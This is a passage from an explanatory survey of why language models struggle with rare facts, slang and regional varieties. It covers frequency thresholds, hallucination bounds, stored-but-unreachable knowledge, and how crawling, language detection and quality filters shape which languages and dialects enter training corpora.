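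The best threshold was 108 documents in English, 502 in Chinese, 3,485 in Arabic and 12 in Spanish. These thresholds don't measure how many documents a model needs to read to recall a fact. In languages written in Latin letters, names often look the same as in English, so the French count for "France" and "Paris" includes English pages. In Arabic, OLMo correctly recalled 209 facts whose counts fell below the threshold.

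Liu and colleagues attribute most of these surprising successes to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. Transfer worked mainly for names and for questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in. It probably helps little with vernacular. OLMo can learn about Bulgaria from English text and answer in Catalan, where the name is *Bulgària*, but English pages contain little about what people in Mainz mean by *Schimmes*.

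### An illustration with a million expressions

Many expressions are so rare that a small difference in the amount of training text can determine whether a model recalls them. Word frequencies usually follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often.

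As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one million expressions share 100 million mentions in a corpus and follow this law exactly. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.39, so the expression at rank *k* has

100,000,000 / (14.39 × k) ≈ 6,950,000 / k

mentions. Suppose also that a model learns an expression once it has read 100 mentions. The condition 6,950,000 / k ≥ 100 holds up to rank 69,500, and the same calculation works for larger and smaller corpora.

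| Mentions in the corpus | Expressions with at least 100 mentions | Share of all mentions that these account for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million (a fiftieth) | about 1,400 | 54% |
| 100 million | about 69,500 | 81% |
| 1 billion (ten times) | about 695,000 | 97% |

A model trained on a fiftieth of the text learns a fiftieth as many expressions, but those still account for more than half of all uses of the expressions in writing. Such a model could seem competent in ordinary conversation while lacking 98% of the expressions learned by the model with 100 million mentions. This may be why a model can be fluent in a regional variety and still fail a test of that variety's vocabulary.

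Models learn more gradually than a cut-off at 100 mentions suggests. BLOOM-176B gained only about ten points per tenfold increase in documents, so more text would help less than the table implies. The model must also be large enough to store what it is trained on. Smith and colleagues found that frequency falls more steeply with rank for scholarly topics, with an exponent of 1.23. With that exponent, ten times the text would lift about 6.5 times as many expressions over the threshold.

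### Why facts seen once set a floor on errors

The frequency curves describe facts that appear in a model's training text. Other work uses the facts that appear there exactly once to estimate how many never appear. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the original result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it to questions and to answers such as "I don't know" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

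Suppose a corpus contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once in the corpus. This share is called the singleton rate. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once in a random sample is close to the chance that the next item will be new. So if the developers collected more text, about 20% of the additional birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the original corpus didn't include.

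Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce such proportions. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, just as it should rain on 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model will give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not read. It cannot work out these dates, and each person has 364 possible wrong ones, so nearly all the birthdays it produces in this way will be false.

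The result for questions, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *s* is the singleton rate, *E* the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* the number of training examples and δ a measure of how far the model is from being calibrated. With s = 20%, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms take off about two points. A perfectly calibrated model would then be wrong at least 18% of the time.

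The model may well remember the birthdays that appear just once in the corpus. In this argument, they only indicate how many other birthdays never appear there.

The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the corpus helps to predict them. It also assumes that the text contains no errors, though Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make matters worse. The original version also assumes that each document states at most one fact and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. Finally, the model has to be calibrated, which is plausible straight after pretraining but less so once developers have trained it as an assistant.

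Kalai and colleagues stress that last point because a model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", even though the floor limits how much it can know from its corpus. They blame the persistence of confident errors largely on tests that, like *KoAGE*, give no credit for admitting ignorance.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that more training text alone cannot bring errors down to zero as long as a model produces statements that are not in that text. Their result rests on the same basic assumptions as the original bound. One version of that bound weakens as the corpus grows, which had left open the possibility that enough text would remove the errors.

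Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records that the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models could produce fewer errors than the theorem predicts because it applies to calibrated models, and these became less calibrated as the share rose. In a separate experiment, Miao and Kearns gave language models extra training on biographies and repeated as little as 5% of the examples. This cut errors by up to 40%, a reduction that was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. They attribute it to the models favouring what they had learned well.

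Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to make errors on facts that appear several times in the training text. But BLOOM-176B missed three quarters of the questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training text. Some of those documents did not contain the answer, but limited capacity or incomplete learning must explain many of the other errors, unless the model had stored the facts and could not retrieve them.

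### How far do the results on facts apply to slang?

A trivia question has a short answer that a program can search for, but a question about slang usually does not. "Mogging" might appear in thousands of posts without the word "outshine" in any of them. Under Kandpal and colleagues' rule, almost none of these posts would count as relevant to the meaning, although a person could learn the word by reading them.

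Researchers who study idioms have therefore counted the expression on its own. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (2024) estimates the frequency of English idioms, including all their inflected forms, from a web corpus of 52 billion words. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* sorts idioms into five frequency groups using text from before 2023. This method is practical, but it treats every appearance as equally informative, so "spill the beans" in a recipe blog counts as much as it does in a dictionary entry.

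Li's results on bridges and museums show why that could mislead. For those with Wikipedia articles in at most five languages, models got the name right 30% of the time and the year of founding or opening right 26% of the time. For those with articles in 16 or more languages, the figures were 73% and 47%. Every page about a famous bridge repeats its name, but few mention the year it opened. Li concludes that each fact needs enough mentions of its own.

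People who use a slang word repeat it every time but almost never define it. They state its origin even less often, which may be why models in the CHIME study explained the meanings of Chinese memes much better than their origins.

A sentence that uses a slang word carries some information about the word's meaning, whereas a sentence about traffic on a bridge doesn't reveal the year the bridge opened. In the Korean test *KoAGE*, Kim and colleagues found that one example sentence raised the share of exact definitions by 13 points for institutional terms and by 20 to 21 points for the other two groups. An ordinary use is thus presumably less useful to a model than a definition, but much more useful than a passing mention of Dante and Florence. However, the Korean models could see the sentence as they answered, and it is uncertain how much the same sentence teaches a model in pretraining.

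The singleton argument also fits slang imperfectly, because slang's meanings are only partly arbitrary. Two thirds of the institutional terms in *KoAGE* are sequences of nouns whose parts supply the meaning, and models defined 37% of those terms exactly from the word alone. They did so for 27% of colloquial words, half of which are blends and abbreviations. In the MIDAS study of idioms in six languages, Kim and colleagues likewise found that the idioms models understood were, on average, closer in meaning to their literal words. A model can get such expressions right without having read them, so the minimum error rate should be lower than for birthdays.

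When an old word gains a new meaning, the familiar sense can crowd out the new one. Similarly, Li found that models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names but 44.6% of those with distinctive names, after allowing for citation counts. The Chinese expression for "fish farming" may have the same problem, because a simple count of its appearances would include every page about actual fish.

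With a model like OLMo, whose training corpus is public, researchers could count the documents that use each slang word and those that explain it, then test which count better predicts whether the model can define the word. If explanations matter more, a few pages on a volunteer wiki could help a model learn a word more than thousands of posts that use it.

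## Is rare knowledge missing, or stored and hard to reach?

Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that cannot answer which band played its first gig there may never have learned this fact, or may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it from that question. For example, some models can answer where Oasis first played but not the reverse question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares the first case to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key.

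A model that never learned a fact needs more or different training text, or more parameters to store it. If the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it, a better question or a few intermediate steps of reasoning may be enough. Both cases produce the same wrong answer, so to tell them apart, researchers look for a hint that would help only a model that has stored the fact. Such hints are hard to write because most also contain information that a model could use to work out an answer it never learned.

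### Completing the original text

Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using the text in which the models had probably encountered each fact. They showed each model the article up to just before the answer, usually about 100 words, and had it continue the text or answer a question about the missing detail. A fact counted as stored if the model got it right in more than half of eight attempts at either task. It counted as recalled if the model passed four questions asked without the article. Two asked for the detail, in different words, and two gave the detail and asked for the subject.

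GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. With extended reasoning, they still could not recall 11% to 12%. Smaller models store fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

The scoring rule accounts for some of the gap between storage and recall. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task or question, it would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) but all four questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Real results are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller. When Calderon and colleagues counted only questions that went in the article's own direction, GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of the facts it had stored.

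Extended reasoning provides better evidence that models store some of the facts they fail to recall. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. These facts need no chain of deductions, so the reasoning probably helps a model find what it has already stored.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored most rare facts but often failed to recall them directly. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of these stored facts, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most-viewed articles and 63.3% from the least-viewed. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

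However, even the rare facts in this test have a Wikipedia article. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritize it in pretraining, and they discarded questions for which a web search did not lead to a single clear answer. A dialect word used mostly in speech has neither a Wikipedia article nor a single clear answer online. The 95% figure therefore measures how many of these Wikipedia facts the best models store, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other text.

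### Giving the first letter

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on words in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave six open-weight models (7 to 72 billion parameters) definitions of 2,406 words from English and Chinese dictionaries and asked for the word that matched each definition. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones never appeared in 21 attempts.

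The models could pick most of these words from four options, but that is weak evidence that they remember them. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with one that roughly fitted the definition, the models chose the substitute 28% to 41% of the time, so they evidently choose by fit as well as by memory.

Models could often name a word they had missed once they were given its first letter. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of unilateralism. Told that the word begins with *u*, it gave "unilateralism" in all 20 further attempts. In a second round of attempts at the English words they had failed to name, the models recovered 11% without a hint and 62% with the correct first letter. For Chinese, where the hint was the first character, the figures were 4.5% and 34%. A wrong letter or character lowered recovery to 5% in English and 1% in Chinese.

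The letter may help a model retrieve the word, or it may just shorten the list of words that could fit. Xia and colleagues cannot fully separate these possibilities. The difference matters little to a user, because the word must already be in the model either way. When the letter pointed to an invented word, the models produced that word in 0 of 1,600 English cases.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open-weight models trivia questions along with the first token of each answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in English and improved every model in six other languages. In Korean the gain was 5 to 19 percentage points. A random first token made the answers worse.

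Sok and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave the right first token before the hint. The hint corrected about two thirds of the errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. "Missing" and "hard to reach" are therefore better seen as the ends of a scale, which fits the proposal by Smith and colleagues that frequent facts leave a stronger signal. A weakly stored fact may be usable only when the question gives strong help.

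### How common associations crowd out rare ones

A stored fact can also lose to a more familiar one. *Knowledge overshadowing* is the name for cases where a model in effect ignores part of a question. Asked for famous female AI scientists, it may answer as if the question were only about AI scientists:

P(answer | female, AI scientist) ≈ P(answer | AI scientist)

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the ignored condition typically has a counterpart, here "male", that appears more often in the training text.

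In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced this crowding to the training text, using OLMo-7B and its public corpus, Dolma. The model completed sentences about food, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 nationalities and cultures, and did the same for clothing. Another model extracted the foods and garments from the answers.

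For each pair of item and culture, such as miso soup and Japan, Li and colleagues counted the documents in Dolma that plausibly link the two. The names had to appear close together, and the culture had to be prominent compared with any others in the document. The contribution score is the number of these documents divided by the number of all documents that mention the item. If a culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean across the cultures for which OLMo had produced the item, Li and colleagues classed the association as memorised. They sorted the remaining answers into three groups.

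| Association | Example | Share of food answers | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised: the corpus links the item to this culture | miso soup for Japan | 4% | 1% |
| Diffuse: the model gives the item for at least half of all cultures | chicken, jeans | 79% | 91% |
| Cross-culture: the corpus links the item to a different culture | kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Weak: a vaguer version of a specific item | "robe" instead of kimono | 5% | 3% |

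Almost all the diffuse garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in Dolma as the memorised ones. That ratio needs some care. For a common item such as a T-shirt, Li and colleagues divide its count by the count of each memorised garment and average the results:

r = (1/N) × Σ count(T-shirt) / count(garment *j*)

where N is the number of memorised garments. The rarest garments dominate such an average. With invented numbers, if "T-shirt" appears a million times and two garments appear 100,000 and 100 times, the two ratios are 10 and 10,000, and r is about 5,000. The typical gap may thus be much smaller than a thousandfold, but the direction is clear, and the items with the highest ratios also tended to turn up for the most cultures.

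"Jeans" is a reasonable guess about what a neighbour from almost anywhere is wearing, so the diffuse answers are mostly uninformative rather than wrong. More worrying, memorised items made up 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none for Trinidad. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised foods (a rank correlation of 0.67), which suggests that some knowledge is missing as well as crowded out by common answers. Li and colleagues did not check whether OLMo could explain Trinidadian dishes that it never offered, so the zero for Trinidad could have either cause.

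A model may know a local fact but give it only when the prompt names the place. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. They then gave seven models questions with two options, one American and one local. Most models did over 10 points better when the question was in English and included a line such as "I live in Turkey" than when it was in the local language without that line. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap. The models had the knowledge in these cases, but a user who simply writes in Turkish would often not get it. Stating the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

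### Does asking in the local language help?

A model asked a question in Telugu might retrieve knowledge that it would miss in English, but it might also answer worse, because most models handle English better. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects across 13 languages and about 80 models. They used general multiple-choice questions, whose answers are the same everywhere, and regional ones from local exams and similar sources. They asked each question in both English and the local language.

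The two sets differ in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues could not simply subtract percentages. They fitted a standard model from educational testing,

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where *b* is the difficulty of a question, θ is the ability of a language model on one set of questions in one language, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for scholarly references. The advantage of the local language is then

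K = (θ_local − θ_English on regional questions) − (θ_local − θ_English on general questions).

As in INCLUDE-2.0, the subtraction removes the model's general trouble with the language.

On general questions, English gave better answers than the local language for every model and language in the main results. Results on regional questions were mixed. For Chinese, the two brackets averaged +0.48 (regional) and −0.44 (general), so K = 0.92, and asking regional questions in Chinese gave better answers. For Telugu and Nepali, they averaged −0.27 and −1.22, so K was about as large, at 0.95, but English still gave better answers to regional questions. K was positive for 98% of all combinations of model and language. The strongest proprietary models, which lose the least when used in other languages, mostly did better in the local language on regional questions.

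Translation may inflate K. The general questions were originally in English and the regional ones in the local language. If translation makes any question harder by an amount *t*, the local language loses *t* relative to English on the general set and gains *t* on the regional set, which adds 2*t* to K. To explain the whole effect, *t* would have to be about 0.35 to 0.5, enough to lower a model's accuracy from 50% to about 40%. Native speakers kept only good translations of the regional questions, so *t* is probably smaller than that, but it is unlikely to be zero.

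All the questions were also multiple-choice, and an advantage in choosing between options may not carry over to free answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested whether 18 open-weight models could name figures such as the sun god in ten mythologies. The models did slightly better on average in English than in the tradition's own language (23% against 19%). English led by 24 points for Greek figures and 18 for Egyptian ones, but the models did 6 or 7 points better in Chinese and Finnish on those traditions' figures. Chelombitko and colleagues attribute these differences to the language in which people document each tradition. The models also missed partly different names in the two languages, so accepting a correct name in either one raised the success rate by 8 points.

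The researchers argue that the models store the names but fail to retrieve them when answering. In English, the models named 26% of the mythological figures, but they chose the right one from ten options 67% of the time. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity identified which mythology a given name belonged to 79% of the time. This is weak evidence for storage, because the name was already in the text the classifier worked from, and spelling alone was enough to get 60% right. Identifying a name's mythology also doesn't show that the models know which figure it belongs to.

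### One account out of two

A model may also give only one answer when the sources give two. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called ElephantBench from web pages that a quality filter had rejected. They looked for pages that disagree about the same fact, such as one that gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another that gives 27 August. After a web-searching model and people checked the questions, 1,094 remained, each with at least two documented answers.

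Kimi-K3, the best of 32 models, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions, gave only some of them to 45.3%, and failed completely on 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did almost as well. As models get larger, their complete failures first become partial answers. From the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to the 397-billion-parameter version, complete failures fell from 81% to 9%, while partial answers rose from 17% to 59%.

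Pan and colleagues counted how many pages in their collection supported each account. Models failed completely less often when the dominant account had more pages. The share of complete answers was higher when the less common account had more pages, by about 15 points for each standard deviation in page count. The counts come from one public corpus, so they only approximate each model's training text.

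The model sometimes stores the account it omits. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points. In two small-model examples, it made the answers less complete because the model treated one account as the consensus and dropped the other. Dropping an account may sometimes give the better answer, since Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a documented account can be a source's mistake. For vernacular, though, both accounts are often right, as with the two senses of "fish farming" in Chinese.

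The low rate of complete failure also reflects how well documented these facts are. Pan and colleagues based their questions on rejected pages, but kept only answers they could confirm in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. The test would therefore have left out a local word that appears only on the rejected pages.

### What to expect for a regional word and a new one

The two explanations make different predictions about an unfamiliar word, and the same hints can be used to check them.

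| Test | If the word is missing | If the word is stored but hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word | Correct only when its parts give the meaning away | Correct in some wordings or languages and wrong in others |
| Name the word from its definition and first letter | Rarely succeeds | Often succeeds |
| Use extended reasoning | Helps only with words that can be decoded | Also helps with words that cannot |
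| See the word in a sentence | Helps as much as it would with an invented word in the same place | Helps more than that |

Knowledge of the Mainz dialect seems mostly missing, because the models that Bui and colleagues tested could neither define most of its words nor supply them from definitions. Some of the words may still be weakly stored, since nobody has tried prompting with their first letters or testing the strongest proprietary models on them. The Spanish words for "car" are closer to being stored but hard to reach. A good model has certainly stored *coche* and *carro*, and when it picks the wrong one for a country, a more common association may have overridden the right one.

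Results on grammar also suggest that a model's hidden knowledge of a language depends on good coverage in the training text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares a direct test of a model's grammar with its answers to grammar questions in a chat. In the best-covered languages, the smaller models scored up to 23 points higher on the direct test, showing knowledge they could not express in chat. In the least-covered languages the gap was only 4 or 5 points, because the models scored close to chance even on the direct test.

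Knowledge of a word coined last month is nearly always missing from the model. If the training text ends before the word existed, the model has nothing to retrieve, and extended reasoning can only decode the word's parts, as with "slopaganda". A sentence that uses the word can still help by letting the model infer the meaning from context, as in the Korean test by Kim and colleagues.

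## Whose language gets into the training text?

When someone in Mainz says *Schimmes*, the word isn't recorded on the web. To reach a language model, it has to pass through five steps. Someone must write it down. The text must be on a page that a crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves copies) is allowed to open, and the crawler must pick that page out of billions. A language detector must then label the page as German. Finally, a quality filter (an automatic rule or classifier that decides which pages stay in a corpus) must keep it. The losses multiply, so if half of a word's uses survived each step, only about 3% (0.5⁵) would end up in the corpus.

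The first step probably loses the most vernacular, because people use it mostly in speech. A video can make a slang word famous even if the only text on its page is a title and a few comments. People type much of their slang in private chats, or in posts that only logged-in users can read. Transcripts of everyday talk would help, but few are online. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) points out this shortage for African American Language.

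### How Common Crawl chooses pages

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that refined versions of Common Crawl made up over 80% of the text used to train GPT-3 and Llama. Each crawl is only a sample of the web. In April 2026, Common Crawl saved 2.19 billion pages from 35.4 million registered domains, an average of about 62 pages per domain.

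That average hides large differences. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, explained the method in reply to *URL seeds?* (Allison, 2024), a question on the project's mailing list. The crawl samples each domain separately, and the size of the sample depends on the domain's rank by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach a domain by following links from others:

H = Σ 1/d

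Here *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from another domain to the one being scored, and the sum covers every domain with such a path. Suppose 1,000 domains link directly to a newspaper and another 10,000 are two links away. The newspaper scores 1,000 + 10,000/2 = 6,000. A dialect forum whose only incoming link is from that newspaper scores 1 + 1,000/2 + 10,000/3 ≈ 3,800, and if the newspaper deletes the link, the forum's score drops to zero. The score doesn't depend on what people write on the forum or how many people read it.

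Common Crawl makes some effort to offset this. The starting points of one older crawl included 3 million pages in 130 less-represented languages, according to Common Crawl's notes. In 2024 the organisation acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites (Common Crawl, 2024).

### Which languages the crawl contains

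In Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl, 40.6% of pages were mainly in English, 1.3% in Turkish, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic, according to its own statistics, as given in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) lists slightly older shares beside numbers of speakers. The last column below divides the first share by the second.

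| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | Speakers (% of people worldwide) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Most of this imbalance seems to come from the web itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 50.5% of the million most visited websites are mainly in English. A billion tokens they sampled from a 2025 crawl resembled those sites in language and subject, except that the sample had less adult content and more German.

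The shares are based on page counts, so they are a poor measure of the amount of text, and they depend on an automatic language detector. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, warns that they probably undercount languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

Coverage falls steeply after the largest languages. In the August 2026 crawl, 122 of the detector's language codes each had less than 0.1% of pages, according to an automatically compiled table, Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. Gujarati, with roughly 65 million native speakers, had 0.0127%, or about one page in 7,900. News is even scarcer. In *Infini-News* (2026), a processed version of Common Crawl's news archive, five small languages have between ten thousand and a million times fewer articles than the five largest, and in some months none.

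These statistics also don't separate the varieties of a language. A page from Chennai counts as English and one from Santiago as Spanish, so the shares don't show gaps like the one between Spain and Equatorial Guinea in the CEREAL collection.

### Websites that block crawlers

A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% of the sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. Compliance is voluntary, but other researchers have found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obey the file.

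Some kinds of sites block AI crawlers more often than others. In one comparison, 4% of shopping sites blocked GPTBot, compared with over 14% of entertainment sites. In a separate set of 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% blocked it, including 55.4% of those that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly factual and 3.7% of those it rates low in factual accuracy. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Blocking is a plausible cause, but the selection of pages in the crawl also changes over time.

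Blocking affects old text less than new text, because the older copies remain in the archive. By August 2025, Common Crawl could no longer collect the pages that supplied over 20% of the text from pre-2024 crawls in FineWeb-Edu, the "educational" part of FineWeb. The pages that replaced them were no worse by FineWeb-Edu's own standard, as the share of FineWeb that met it rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

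Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not look at dialect or slang, so any effect on vernacular is an inference. News sites rarely write in slang, but they explain it to outsiders, as they did with "mogging". A corpus without news sites would keep many uses of a new word but lose some of its clearest definitions. The effect may also differ between developers, since some publishers, such as *Bild* and *Le Monde*, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block others.

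### Pages with the wrong language label

Developers of an English corpus usually discard pages that a detector does not recognise as English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose pages this affects. They gathered 10.3 million websites with a page about their creators, extracted the creators' locations, occupations and interests, and ran ten common filters, including four language detectors, on another page from each site.

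Lucy and colleagues simulated filtering web pages by removing those with the lowest scores. With one language detector, CLD2, a page from an English-language site was 2.4 times as likely to be removed if the site was associated with Eastern Asia as with Northern Europe. Common Crawl uses CLD2 for its language statistics. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the topic and length of the pages. They found two causes. Detectors mistook English paragraphs for another language when they contained local names of people, places or products. Other pages did mix languages, which is normal in much of the world, but many pipelines give each document a single language label.

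Lucy and colleagues probably understate the problem, because they began with pages that another language detector had already rated as more likely English than not. A post that mixes Tamil and English in every sentence may never have entered their data. Common Crawl has since worked with language communities to build CommonLID, a test of language detectors on web text in 109 languages (Common Crawl).

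### How a quality filter works

A raw crawl is full of menus, privacy policies, computer code, pornography and pages stuffed with search keywords. Developers remove these with software because billions of pages are too many to check by hand. The simplest filters apply fixed rules. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a block list. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model remove pages that are too short, repeat themselves or contain too few common words such as "the" and "with".

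Other filters learn from examples. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. As "high-quality" text, they took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. As "low-quality" text, they took 240 million words from a random sample of Common Crawl. A simple classifier then learned to tell the two apart:

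P(high quality) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each *x* measures how often a certain word or short phrase appears on a page. Its weight *w* is positive if that word or phrase is more typical of the reference text and negative if it is more typical of the crawl. The constant *b* shifts the score, and σ again turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Developers keep the pages with high scores or sample them more often.

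The score estimates how much a page resembles encyclopedias, books and popular news compared with the rest of the web. The procedure doesn't check whether the page is accurate or well written. A grandmother's story in dialect and a page of spam can both score low because neither resembles those sources.

Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Opinion pieces about the presidential election scored 35 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100) than pieces about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, which suggests that text with slang may score low too, since people use slang mostly when they talk to each other. Papers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each of these effects was modest on its own. For example, a school in an area with twice the home values scored one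 point higher on average.

The scores also had little to do with other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction.

*AboutMe* found that filters favour different kinds of pages depending on their reference text. Filters that used pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news sites, while a filter trained on Wikipedia alone favoured research, film and music. Filters also tended to prefer individuals' pages to those of organisations, the opposite of what Lucy and colleagues had expected. Gopher's rules, for instance, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Individuals write longer pages with more running text, whereas many companies publish little more than lists of products. So filters do not simply remove ordinary people's writing, but this does not show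 that they keep vernacular writing, since a personal blog can be in standard English.

Some newer filters use a language model to assess text. For FineWeb-Edu, a model rated half a million passages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model was trained to predict those ratings. The filter kept passages that scored at least 3, which would exclude most forum threads full of slang.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

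*Data Caricatures* is the most detailed study of how one variety of English, African American Language, appears in training text. Many African Americans speak this variety, which has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and speakers can leave out "is", as in "he at home". Deas and colleagues searched 12 public corpora, mostly English, with a classifier that estimates from a text's wording how likely it is to be in this variety. They searched eight of the corpora in full and large samples of the other four.

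| Corpus | Documents from Common Crawl (%) | Documents flagged as African American Language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 100 | 0.18 |
| RefinedWeb | 100 | 0.12 |
| Dolma | 78 | 0.12 |
| C4 without its block list | 100 | 0.11 |
| The Pile | 3 | 0.08 |
| C4 | 100 | 0.07 |
| OpenWebText | 0 | 0.03 |
| Dolmino-mix | 83 | 0.03 |
| FineWeb (sample) | 100 | 0.03 |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 96 | 0.02 |
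| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 100 | 0.01 |
| RedPajama | 88 | 0.007 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 100 | 0.0009 |

RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, has the highest share of flagged documents, 200 times that of FineWeb-Edu, one of the most strictly filtered corpora. C4 allows a closer comparison because it exists both with and without its block list. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of the flagged ones. It also changed the mix of grammatical features. Leaving out "is" was the most common feature before the block list was applied and much rarer afterward.

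These shares depend on the classifier, which was trained on tweets. Three native speakers of the variety checked 1,054 of the C4 texts it flagged and found features of the variety in only a minority.

| Classifier's probability | Flagged texts with features of the variety (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 45 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 31 |
| Above 0.9 | 23 |

The classifier was least accurate on the texts it was most confident about. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, with no sentences in the variety. After weighting by the number of documents in each row, about 42% of the flagged texts were genuine. If that rate held for all of C4, the variety's estimated share would fall from 0.07% to about 0.03%. The other corpora would need separate checks because they contain different amounts of keyword spam. Nobody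 measured how many genuine texts the classifier missed, and counting those would raise the estimates.

The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but the variety is so rare in all 12 corpora that errors of this size hardly matter. A fair share is harder to define. Deas and colleagues compare the figures with the population of the United States, but many speakers use standard English in public writing, so even a perfect copy of the web would contain less of the variety than everyday speech does.

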